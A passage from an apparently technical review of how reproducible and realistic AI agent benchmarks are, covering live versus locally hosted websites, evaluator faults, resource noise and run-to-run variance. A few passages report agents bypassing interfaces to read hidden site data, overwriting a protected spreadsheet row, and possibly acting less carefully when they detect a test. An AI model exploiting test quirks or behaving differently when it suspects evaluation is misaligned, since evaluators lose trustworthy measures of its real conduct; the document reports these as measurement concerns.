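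Under these rules, Operator scored 68.6%, which is 18.4 points below the 87% that OpenAI had reported. Its score ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The drop from OpenAI's figure is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how unreliable the old benchmark was, because some of it comes from a harder test. Akkil and colleagues also removed easy questions that a model could answer from memory, which had made up about 15% of WebVoyager, and added harder ones. Their results don't show how much of the drop these changes caused.

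The paper also reports that its two judges agreed 95.9% of the time, which is good evidence that the criteria are clear. But this agreement shows only that two people reach the same verdict on the same recording, not that an agent would get the same score in a second run.

### How far a careful procedure can help

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, accept that live websites change daily and try to limit the damage. They tested Microsoft's Fara-1.5 browser agents on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and their own WebTailBench as follows:

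1. Before the test, they update tasks that depend on dates. For WebTailBench, they revised 270 tasks to replace old dates and clarify the wording.
2. They run the browser through Browserbase, a hosting service whose sessions websites block less often.
3. They repeat only the tasks that a website blocked, this time without Browserbase.
4. They score each benchmark with the model-based judge that its developers published.
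5. They do all of this three times and report the average.

Because only blocked tasks are repeated, an agent gets no second chance after its own mistakes. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of chance, and updating the dates keeps tasks possible. These measures are a reasonable answer to most of the faults in OSWorld and WebVoyager when several agents are compared in the same month.

It works less well across years or laboratories. Awadallah and colleagues can't restore a page that its owner has removed, and an updated task differs slightly from the one earlier agents attempted. They also had to use published scores for some competing agents. On WebVoyager, their largest model scored 89.3% and Operator scored 87%. That 2.3-point lead means little because OpenAI didn't report which tasks it had removed, and Operator scored 68.6% under different rules and on harder tasks.

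The procedure also doesn't test the end of many state-changing tasks. When the agent stops to ask for the user's approval, the testing software sends a standard reply telling it to continue without crossing a "critical point", such as a payment. In WebTailBench, stopping at such a point counts as success if continuing would require the agent to invent personal details. The testers avoid placing real orders this way, but don't learn whether the agent would have placed the right one.

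### Containers that still depend on the outside

Hosting the software locally prevents drift only if everything the task needs is local. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Version 2.0 started each task from a fixed container image, but the containers could still reach the internet. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine of the 89 tasks broke because something outside the container had changed. Version 2.1 corrected these and 19 others.

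A local benchmark can also lose tasks when its data can't be downloaded. *Web$hell* covers only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 couldn't be downloaded. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

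### Unclear tasks and faulty evaluators

An ambiguous instruction can make a benchmark's results vary between runs, even if the container is reset each time. One OSWorld task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent may select both paragraphs at once and change the empty line too, or format them one at a time and leave it alone. Both readings are sensible, but if the evaluator accepts only one, the same agent can pass one run and fail the next. XLANG Lab now accepts both.

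ServiceNow's corrected version of WebArena is the most thorough attempt to fix such faults in a local web benchmark. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, in which ServiceNow rewrote ambiguous instructions and repaired evaluators that didn't match their tasks. It reports that these changes reduced false negatives (correct attempts marked as failures) by about 11% for the one agent tested.

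Some of the original evaluators were too lax. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a data-retrieval task in which the agent opens the right page but returns nothing, and the original evaluator passes it because it checks only the page. The new version requires the agent to reply in a fixed format that states what kind of operation it carried out, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. Other evaluators were too strict about wording, so the new version converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before comparing an answer with the stored one.

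ServiceNow also stopped using language models as judges, citing stability and reproducibility in *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*. The new evaluator applies fixed rules to the agent's reply and to a saved record of the traffic between the browser and the website, so testers can score an old run again without starting the website. If changing the evaluator changes the score of a saved run, neither the agent nor the website caused the difference.

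Each result also contains two checksums, which are short codes, one calculated from the evaluator's program and the other from the list of tasks. If anyone edits either, its checksum changes. A subset's name alone can be misleading, because the paper describes the benchmark's "Hard" subset as 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation gives it 258.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* that evaluator faults lower some scores more than others, which makes the faults matter more. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 WebArena tasks. Gan and colleagues reset the containers before each evaluation and ran GPT-5.5 with a memory aid that records what the agent has found and done. In some runs they also gave it written guides to the websites. People then reviewed every attempt that the evaluator had marked as a failure.

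| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Successful after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory aid, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory aid and guides, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory aid and guides, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The evaluator missed between 9 and 14 successes in each setting, or 5.45 to 8.49 points. By its count, the agent with only the memory aid failed six more tasks when allowed ten more steps. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer who trusted the automatic scores might have concluded that longer runs harm the agent. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so some of the evaluator's passes may also be wrong.

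### Slow programs and small machines

Two laboratories can use the same virtual machine image and setup script and still start their agents from different states, because one has faster machines. An OSWorld task asks the agent to paste a screenshot "where my cursor is located". The setup script opens a document and presses the down key eight times, which puts the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, some key presses do nothing and the cursor ends up in the wrong place. On Amazon's cloud, the word processor at first took a minute to open. XLANG Lab changed the scripts to wait for each program to load and made the virtual machine images smaller.

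Memory can have a larger effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system shut down a container as soon as it used more than the recommended memory, so a brief spike could end an attempt. These and other infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. The rate fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit.

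Tripling the limit made no clear difference to the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points over the strictest setting. Almost 4 of those points came between the tripled limit and no limit, while the rate of infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. Having enough memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible before, so the limit partly determines which model scores best. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistics programs and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the calculation themselves and need very little.

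The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the laboratories used matching setups. It also suggests setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off for each task. Terminal-Bench's developers have since adopted this idea, and in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, with the method for calibrating the benchmark's resources.

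Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on web applications. A slow response from a WebArena shop could cause an agent to click twice or give up, so testers have reason to report their hardware for these benchmarks too.

### The model's own variation

A language model may act differently each time it runs, even on the same software and hardware. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to zero. Small rounding differences in parallel calculations can still change a word.

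*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs by having coding agents attempt each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified ten times. It tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, totaling 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two attempts at the same problem usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and an early difference could lead to an entirely different solution.

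In several of these tests, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If two equally good agents varied this much and each ran once, their scores would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. If each ran ten times, their average scores would differ by more than 2 points less than once in 300 comparisons. Only repeated runs can reduce this kind of error, and they are much more practical when the test environment is easy to reset.

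When agents complete very few tasks, their ranking can be uncertain even if every task starts from the same state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) hosts 23 open-source business applications in containers, fixes each program's version, settings and data, and restores the initial state before each task. Of the 106 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each completed four, and GPT-5.5 completed two. But GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on partial credit, 43.8% to 37.0%. A difference of two completed tasks could easily be chance, so the order of the two GPT models remains unclear.

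Li and colleagues ran each model on Toolathlon three times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed an average of 38.6% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. It completed 56 of the 108 tasks (51.9%) at least once but only 22 (20.4%) every time. The average implies that, of the 34 tasks it completed in some runs but not others, it completed 25 twice and nine once.

These counts and the formula for σ give a rough estimate of how much the overall score should vary if each attempt is an independent draw. For a task that an agent completes once or twice in three attempts, the standard estimate of p(1 − p) is 1/3. The 34 inconsistent tasks therefore give √(34 ÷ 3) ÷ 108, or 3.1 points, close to the 2.7 that Li and colleagues observed.

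The check doesn't show why an attempt succeeded one day and failed the next. The model may have chosen a different action, or a remote service may have responded slowly or returned different data. Because Toolathlon mixes remote services with local applications, its results don't separate these causes. Reporting the repeated runs separately for tasks that use only local applications would help, though those tasks may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

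Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 8-point lead over GPT-5 on Toolathlon is far larger than the variation between runs, so that part of the ranking is reliable. But GPT-5 scored 30.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 29.9%, and three runs are too few to establish which is better.

### When the copy stays the same and the service changes

Drift also affects local copies, but there it is harder to notice. When speedtest.net removed its CSV export, OSWorld's task broke and somebody had to repair it. With a local copy of the site, the task would have kept working, and agents would still earn credit for using an option the live site no longer has. The score would stay repeatable but gradually become less relevant as the live site changed.

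A copy of a website can also be too reliable to show how agents handle common failures. *WAREX* (Kara et al.) added such failures to WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL by interfering with the network traffic, and success rates dropped significantly. Testers can include these failures and still keep a benchmark repeatable. As with REAL's built-in errors, they can decide in advance which request will fail, so that every agent faces the same fault.

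The published answers to fixed tasks may also eventually end up in the text that developers use to train new models, a risk that Akkil and colleagues raise about web benchmarks in general. A model that has memorised an answer will give it in every run, so repeating the test won't reveal the memorisation.

Developers can update a local copy on a schedule and number each version, but they then need to show how the new scores compare with the old ones. Terminal-Bench's developers published results for the same agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model gained the most, improving by 12.1%. A reader who saw only the two scores might have attributed the gain to a better model instead of repairs to the benchmark.

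## How realistic local copies are and whether their results carry over

A repeatable score on a local copy can still be a poor predictor of how an agent would do on the real service. How well it predicts this depends on what the copy and the service have in common and how much their differences affect agents.

### Five parts of realism

People who call a test environment realistic may mean any of five things:

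- Software behaviour: how the program responds to each action, including its errors, limits and permissions.
- Data: how much the program has stored, and how messy it is.
- Appearance: what the agent sees on the screen.
- Other people: whether anyone else sends messages or edits files while the agent works.
- Access: what the agent has to get past before it can start, such as a login page or a CAPTCHA.

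An environment can be strong in one of these and weak in another. *WebHarbor* counts 201,946 images in its own 153 websites and only 56 in the 98 websites of CUA-Gym. In CUA-Gym's version of Amazon, pictures of scenery appear where product pictures should be. This could mislead an agent that relies on screenshots but wouldn't affect one that reads only text. CUA-Gym's tasks can still resemble real work. In one, the agent checks every open pull request across a team's projects and comments on those with failing tests, unless somebody already has. Online-Mind2Web uses real pages throughout, but none of its 300 tasks requires a login, so it can't include work like this.

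Live websites have features that simulated ones often lack. Akkil and colleagues list advanced date pickers, range selectors, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and graphics that the page's code doesn't describe. An agent that finds buttons by reading the code could do well on a plain copy but miss a control on the real site.

The clearest measurements concern the amount of data. When Zeng and colleagues gave their simulated services more starting data but kept the instructions the same, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded far less often. In Toolathlon, Li and colleagues found that roughly 15% to 35% of attempts, depending on the model, included a tool reply too long to show the model in full. Most models succeeded less often in those attempts, even though many of the tasks were simple, such as comparing prices. The long replies may not be the only cause, because they were more common in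 some tasks than in others.

Existing data also let testers write more natural instructions. In one Toolathlon task, the agent audits the security of a group of servers and records the results in the "Week3" sheet of a Google spreadsheet. Li and colleagues leave the format out of the instruction because the agent can work it out from the sheets for the first two weeks. If the spreadsheet were empty, they would have to describe every column, which few real users would do.

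### An empty Gmail account or a full Poste.io inbox?

Testers could give an agent either a new Gmail account with three messages or a Poste.io mailbox with 400. Gmail is the real product, but hardly anyone's mailbox has only three messages.

| Part of realism | New Gmail account | Full Poste.io mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Software behaviour | Gmail's own labels, search and limits | A real mail server that uses folders |
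| Data | Three messages | 400 messages from many senders |
| Appearance | Gmail's pages | Different pages |
| Other people | Nobody writes unless the testers arrange it | Nobody writes unless the testers arrange it |
| Access | Google's login and identity checks | A username and password |

If the agent works through tool calls, it never sees either program's pages, so appearance doesn't matter.

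Poste.io is more realistic for testing whether an agent can find a student's latest homework in a crowded inbox. If the inbox held only three messages, the agent could open them all. Gmail is better for testing whether an agent can log in to a Google account, apply a label, or recover from a Gmail error message.

Some faults appear only when an agent uses real software with realistic data. For example, suppose an agent that archives old invoices never requests a second page of results from the Gmail API. It makes no mistake in an account with three messages. Poste.io, a locally hosted mail server, holds enough messages but doesn't have Gmail's API. Only a Gmail account with enough matching invoices to run onto a second page would expose the fault.

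Testers can import messages into an account on a real service so that it isn't empty, but they would still have to maintain the account and reset it after each run. For many tests, whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much Gmail's particular behaviour matters.

### Is bot detection part of the job?

*WebCoach* (2025) argues for testing on live websites. It uses WebVoyager because real users also face login pages, changing content and redesigned interfaces, and an agent that works only without such obstacles is of little use to them. *TimeWarp* treats CAPTCHAs and similar defences as interference with the test, and predicts that websites will become more restrictive. Akkil and colleagues accept that CAPTCHAs are a realistic challenge but want testers to minimise their effect on scores, to keep comparisons between agents fair.

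Much of this disagreement comes from asking two questions with one score. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, points out that a failure on a live site mixes what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. Its developers keep the task and the method of collecting data fixed and compare the shops. The same separation works for agents:

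chance that the task gets done = chance that the site lets the agent in × chance that the agent succeeds once inside

If agent A gets into 60% of sites and completes 80% of the tasks there, it finishes 48% of all tasks. If agent B gets into 90% and completes 55%, it finishes 49.5%. Someone choosing between them today might prefer B, but a developer looking for the more capable model should prefer A, since access may depend mostly on the browser and network address.

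*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of score. For the official scores, the agents used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. Because this service adds cost and makes the results harder for others to reproduce, the paper also reports success rates that exclude attempts ended by a blocked page or a lost browser connection. The official scores are closer to what a customer of the service would get, but they partly measure the service rather than the agents.

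It is odd to reward an agent for passing a CAPTCHA, since websites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out. The agent's best response may be to hand the page to the user. Testing agents on cookie notices and pop-ups makes more sense because human visitors have to deal with them too, and testers can include them without using live sites. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to locally hosted sites that use text and images from real ones.

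Most people's work online also involves logging in, which local sites can include more easily than live ones. About a third of WebHarbor's tasks (1,117 of 3,518) require the agent to log in, while only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks explicitly asks it to sign in. WebHarbor's developers also switched off WebArena's automatic login, put the username and password in the instructions, and ran four small agents on 226 tasks. All four did worse than with automatic login, by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. The test didn't cover the phone codes and identity checks that OSWorld's users met on Google, because these agents needed only a password.

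### Adding colleagues and interruptions

An agent tested on a live shopping site uses a real service, but it doesn't have to deal with colleagues who change their minds while it is working. In *OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, 10 of the 108 tasks change during the attempt, for example because a new email or chat message arrives.

In one of these tasks, which involves purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request. A later correction changes the budget and the supplier rules again. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of a Salesforce purchase. An agent that checked the chat only at the start would have followed outdated rules and might not have detected the error.

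Both models earned about 45% of the available partial credit on tasks that change partway through, compared with about 49% across the whole benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to establish that the new messages caused the lower scores.

Six tasks have moving interfaces. In one, an advertisement drifts across a travel site, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent must ask its user for something in six tasks, including the expense claim that a new email changes partway through. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. When an application for a visa document lacked proof of funds, weaker agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking.

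Testers could arrange some of this on remote services, for example by having a script email the agent's Gmail account, but they couldn't make a travel site move its advertisement at a chosen moment. Although live sites change constantly, testers can't make the same change happen for every agent. An invented website can therefore be more realistic than a real one for office work that depends on other people.

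Local sites also give agents shortcuts that real services might not. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a review of 216 attempts, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Opus 4.7 on each task. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%, for example by using browser functions to read a site's internal records. A real bank would keep most of those records on its own servers, where the browser could not access them. An agent that relies on this method may therefore do worse on the real site than its score suggests. The paper also warns that agents may learn to exploit quirks of self-hosted environments over time.

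An agent may also be able to tell that an environment is artificial. WebHarbor's accounts have email addresses such as alice.j@test.com and the password "TestPass123!", and some instructions mention a "demo account". A capable model could infer that no real person or money is involved, and might then be less careful about a purchase than it would be with a customer's card. Testers could check for this by running the same tasks with ordinary names and email addresses, then comparing how often the agent asks for confirmation before buying something.

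### Do agents rank the same on copies and live sites?

*WebHarbor* compares four agents' scores on live WebVoyager with their scores on copies of the same websites. One of them, Orchard-4B, comes from *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents. The model has about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
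| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 points |

All four agents scored higher on the copies, and their ranking stayed the same. A random order would match the live ranking 1 time in 24, or about 4%. Doing better than random is easy here, though, because one of the Qwen models has almost 60 times as many parameters as the other, and nearly any benchmark would rank the larger one higher.

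The gaps between the agents' scores carried over less well than their ranking. Orchard-4B led GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on live sites but by only 3.8 on the copies. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.80, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a rising straight line. With only four agents, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in ten.

WebHarbor's developers attribute the higher scores on the copies to the absence of outdated content and access restrictions. That explanation may not fit three of the four agents. Their live scores of 74.1%, 66.4% and 52.6% are identical to figures that Yang and colleagues had published in June 2026, although the 74.1% there belongs to an agent called OpenWebRL-4B. Yang and colleagues had already reduced both problems by using a browser service that solved CAPTCHAs and a 595-task version of WebVoyager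 in which other researchers had removed impossible tasks and updated old ones.

If WebHarbor's developers reused those figures, outdated pages and blocks can explain little of the 4.4 to 10.2 points that these three agents gained. The copies may be easier, perhaps because they have fewer pages for an agent to get lost in. Yang and colleagues didn't report a score for GPT-5.1, so its live result must come from another test. Different conditions in that test could be one reason GPT-5.1 gained the most.

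How attempts were judged could also shift the results. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge WebVoyager attempts, while WebHarbor's protocol uses GPT-4.1. Akkil and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic judges disagreed with a person on 20% to 40% of WebVoyager attempts. With judges that unreliable, a 4.4-point difference between two tests is hard to interpret.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, includes a similar check with three models. Its developers wrote 70 extra tasks for real websites. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of the simulated tasks and 31.4% of the real ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o completed 3.4% and 5.7%. The order was the same again, which would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4o was clearly last on both, but GPT-5 completed only five more real tasks than Gemini, 22 to 17, which could easily be luck. The real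 tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so the lower scores can't be attributed to live websites alone.

Agents can also rank differently on live and rebuilt websites. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scores 84.3% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking scores 82.1%. On REAL, which uses rebuilt websites, Qwen scores 27.3% and GUI-Owl scores 44.6%. This is only weak evidence that rebuilding the websites changed the ranking, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks and Qwen's lead on WebVoyager is small.

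These comparisons make it likely that an agent that scores much higher than another on local copies will also score higher on live sites. They provide little evidence that the size of its lead will carry over, or that agents with close scores will rank in the same order.

### Does practice on copies help on live sites?

Training is another way to test whether copies resemble real websites. If training an agent only on copies improves its performance on live sites, the copies must share something important with those sites.

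Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to imitate 412 successful attempts by a larger model, then continued its training with reinforcement learning on live websites. WebHarbor's developers started from the same imitation-trained model but ran the reinforcement learning on 2,288 tasks from 123 of their local copies. They used the same training method, and GPT-4.1 again judged success.

| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebHarbor test set | WebArena |
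|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| After imitation only | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Then trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Then trained on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% | 28.8% |

The agent trained on copies averaged 75.8% on the two live benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for the one trained on live sites. The copy-trained agent had never practised on copies of WebVoyager's 15 websites. Its training may have helped more directly on Online-Mind2Web, because it had practised on copies of many of that benchmark's sites, though with different tasks.

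The 5.2-point lead is uncertain because WebHarbor's developers took the 70.6% from Yang and colleagues' paper, and the live sites may have changed between the two measurements. The developers also left blocked attempts out of their own agent's score, whereas Yang and colleagues' official scores count every task. If outside problems had ended 7% of Yang and colleagues' attempts, excluding those attempts would have raised the 70.6% to 75.9% and erased the lead.

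The training differed in step limits as well as websites. WebHarbor's developers let their agent take up to 50 steps per attempt. Yang and colleagues started with a limit of 15 and later raised it to 30. When they used 30 from the start, their agent's WebVoyager score was 7.4 points lower, so the step limit alone can change the score by more than the difference between the two agents. WebHarbor's developers trained only one model, so it is unclear how much the result of a second training run would differ.

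A more direct comparison supports the weaker claim that training on copies helps on live sites. On the 128 information-finding tasks from Online-Mind2Web that were valid for all three trained agents, the agent trained on copies scored 15.1 points higher than the one trained by imitation alone. Both agents attempted the same live tasks, so blocked pages and different task lists can't explain the gain.

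WebArena offers the fairest comparison between training on copies and training on live sites, because both agents were tested on the same local software and a program checked the results. The agent trained on WebHarbor's copies completed 28.8% of 226 tasks, and the agent trained on live sites completed 20.4%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This favours WebHarbor's training for tasks like WebArena's, but that training and the test both used locally hosted sites, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage carries over to live sites.

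Reinforcement learning raised the live-trained agent's scores on live sites by 14 to 20 points over imitation alone. But on WebHarbor's test set, that agent scored 9.4 points lower than the imitation-only version and tied with the original model. It also scored lower than the imitation-only version on WebArena, which a different team built, so the cause can't be a quirk of WebHarbor's copies.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Both local benchmarks include many tasks that change stored data, while the live ones mostly ask for information. The agent trained on copies had its largest advantage over the live-trained agent, 21.4 points, on WebArena's transactions. An agent may become very good at finding facts on real websites without learning to complete an order. When scores on a local benchmark and a live one disagree, testers should compare the tasks before concluding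 that the copies are at fault.

### When strong agents pass nearly everything

WebHarbor's test set has 306 tasks, and the strongest agents complete most of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes 86.7% according to scripts that check the final data and answer, and 95.4% according to a language model that reviews the whole attempt. (*WebHarbor* says it exceeds 95% on both measures, but the results table gives 86.7% for the scripts.) That leaves about 41 failures according to the scripts and 14 according to the language model.

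GPT-6 Astra is less than five points from the maximum score under the model judge, while the two scoring methods disagree by 8.7 points. The test set therefore can't reliably separate GPT-6 Astra from stronger agents, though it is still difficult for small models.

The developers chose these tasks partly by running five models and keeping tasks on which the scripts and the model judge usually agreed. This removes many tasks with faulty scripts, but it may also remove legitimate tasks whose results are hard to judge. It also partly explains the high agreement they report, between 87% and 99.6% depending on the agent.

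The software around a model affects these scores too. GPT-5.5 passed 26.9% of the tasks, as graded by script, when it worked only through a browser. It passed 79.7% with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that the developers gave browser tools. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell from 26.4% to 1.0% with the same change. Any claim about how well a model does on copies or on live sites therefore needs to specify the agent software it used.

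Benchmarks that use locally hosted websites can be hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* uses self-hosted websites, and the best agent in its June 2026 results, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

### A paired test of copies and real services

To learn whether scores transfer, testers need to run the same agents on the same tasks in both places. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that agents in a comparison should face the same kinds of tasks, access rules, evaluator and resource limits. It recommends paired, repeated runs as a way to add some control to live tests. Applied to copies, that could work as follows:

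1. Choose a service that testers can also host themselves, such as GitLab, and get the company's permission to test agents on its public site.
2. Put the same projects, accounts and messages on the public site, on a self-hosted GitLab, and on a website rebuilt to look like GitLab.
3. Run each agent on each task in all three places during the same week, with the same instructions, agent software and step limit. Vary which place comes first.
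4. Reset everything and repeat until each agent has attempted each task four times in each place.
5. Check the final data with the same rules everywhere, and record blocked attempts separately from failures.

Comparing the three versions helps to identify why results differ. The public site and the self-hosted GitLab run essentially the same program, so a difference in results between them would point to access, speed or other effects of the remote service. A difference between the self-hosted GitLab and the rebuilt website would point to something the rebuilders changed or left out.

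For any two agents, A and B, testers can then calculate how much the gap between them changes:

D = (A's score on the copy − B's score on the copy) − (A's score on the live site − B's score on the live site)

If D is zero, the copy preserves the gap between the two agents' scores, even if it is easier for both. For Orchard-4B and GPT-5.1 in WebHarbor's comparison, D is 3.8 − 18.2, or −14.4 points.

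With 200 tasks and four attempts at each, chance variation between runs would give each score a standard error of at most 1.8 points. D combines four scores, so its standard error would be at most 3.5 points. Testers could be fairly confident that a change of more than 7 points wasn't due to the agents' randomness, at least for those 200 tasks. They would need to test other services and tasks to learn whether the result holds more widely.

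The experiment should include at least eight agents, some of them close in ability to test whether copies can tell such agents apart. Eight agents can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so the rankings on the copy and the public site would be very unlikely to match completely by chance. Eight agents would make 6,400 attempts on the public site. If each attempt takes 0.2 minutes of labour, as in the earlier cost example, they would require about 21 hours on top of the setup.

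Testers should also read the attempts when an agent repeatedly passes a task on one version of a site and fails it on the other. If the agent succeeds on the rebuilt site because all the results appear on one page, the developers can add the missing page limit and rerun the task to see whether that closes the gap.

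## Benchmarks that mix remote and local services

A single task can involve both remote services and local applications. In one Toolathlon task, the agent reads emails about accepted papers and updates a researcher's personal website. The emails are in a Poste.io mailbox on the testers' own machine, but the website's files are on GitHub. Before each attempt, the testers have to refill the mailbox and restore the website project on GitHub, whose servers they don't control.

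### Where Toolathlon draws the line

Toolathlon gives agents 32 MCP servers. Li and colleagues state where each server's data are and whether its tools can change them:

| Location of the data | Can the tools change them? | Number | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | No | 13 | arXiv (two servers), Fetch, Google Maps, HowToCook, Hugging Face, Playwright, 12306, Scholarly, Weights & Biases, Yahoo Finance, YouTube (two servers) |
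| Remote | Yes | 7 | GitHub, Google Calendar, Google Cloud, Google Forms, Google Sheets, Notion, Snowflake |
| Local | Yes, except PowerPoint | 11 | Canvas, Poste.io, WooCommerce, Kubernetes, Excel, Word, PowerPoint, PDF tools, file system, Git, Memory |
| Both | Yes | 1 | Terminal |

Most of the local servers work on the tester's own files, so they never needed a remote version. Li and colleagues could have used remote versions of four applications that people often use over the internet: Canvas, email, the online shop, and Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across a group of machines. They host all four locally in containers instead.

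They say they used the most representative applications where they could, and hosted software locally where a realistic starting state would be hard to create remotely. Their examples suggest that a remote service is suitable if the agent only reads from it or if one account can hold all the starting data, and that tasks needing many accounts require a locally hosted application.

The seven remote services that agents can change fit this rule well. One account can own a spreadsheet, a Notion page or a Snowflake table, even one that lists hundreds of customers. One GitHub task involves a project with more than ten developers, but a script can create the whole history from one account because Git stores the author of each change as a name and an email address.

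The rule explains the four hosted applications less well. Canvas fits because every student needs an account, but the other three don't. Testers can import messages from any number of senders into one mailbox, a shopkeeper can enter hundreds of products from one account, and a Kubernetes cluster doesn't need many users.

These cases fit better with a rule that an application should be hosted locally if its data are laborious to restore and good open-source software can do the same job. Canvas and Kubernetes are open source, and Poste.io and WooCommerce are reasonable substitutes for Gmail and Shopify. No open-source program has all the features of Google Sheets or Notion and the same interface. By this rule, GitHub is the service that Li and colleagues could most easily have replaced with a local application, since WebArena already used GitLab for similar work. Keeping GitHub lets them test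 agents on the interface that most programmers use, but they have to clean up a remote account.

For the 13 read-only servers, both rules favour the remote service because there should be nothing to reset. However, "read-only" describes a server's tools, and an agent may have other ways to change the same service. Hugging Face's server can't edit anything, but one Toolathlon task asks the agent to create a model page on Hugging Face and upload files, and another asks it to add licence information to dataset pages. For the licence task, Li and colleagues leave an access token in the agent's working folder so that the agent can make the change from the terminal or with a Python program.

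Testers therefore have to reset at least eight remote services, not seven. When planning resets, they should check every credential the agent can reach as well as its list of tools.

### Answers that the evaluator looks up

Li and colleagues prepare a starting state for 72 tasks, using a setup script, a folder of starting files, or both. The script runs just before the agent starts. If a task has local and remote parts, the script has to set up both, and the attempt is valid only if both setups succeed.

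A graduate student took four to six hours on average to write a task with its setup and evaluator, and each round of checking took about five more hours per task. For 108 tasks, that is roughly 430 to 650 hours of writing and about 540 hours for each round of checks. Li and colleagues avoided building a copy of Google Sheets by using existing services, but they would have had to do most of the writing and checking with any software.

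Setup scripts can't control facts that the agent reads from live services. Some tasks ask about NVIDIA's current shareholders or today's train times, so a stored answer would soon be wrong. For these tasks, the evaluator looks up the fact after the agent has finished and compares it with the agent's answer.

Having the evaluator query the remote service again works well for facts that rarely change. Suppose the evaluator checks a fact six minutes after the agent did. If the fact changes once every 90 days, the chance of a change in those six minutes is about 1 in 21,600. If it changes at random once an hour on average, the chance of a change, which would make a correct agent fail, is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Testers can avoid this by saving the reply the agent receives and giving it to the evaluator.

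A live evaluator also can't fairly score an old recording. If a laboratory saves an attempt in July and scores it again in November, the evaluator will compare the July answer with facts from November. Looking up the expected answer each time keeps it correct, but the task can still get harder or easier, since one month's list of shareholders may be harder to read than the next month's.

### Ten workers, one set of applications

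Li and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes, using ten workers and a Linux system with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory. Each task took a worker about 6.5 minutes on average. Three runs would take about three and a half hours. Most of the models they tested cost less than $1 per task, so model fees for three runs would usually be less than $324.

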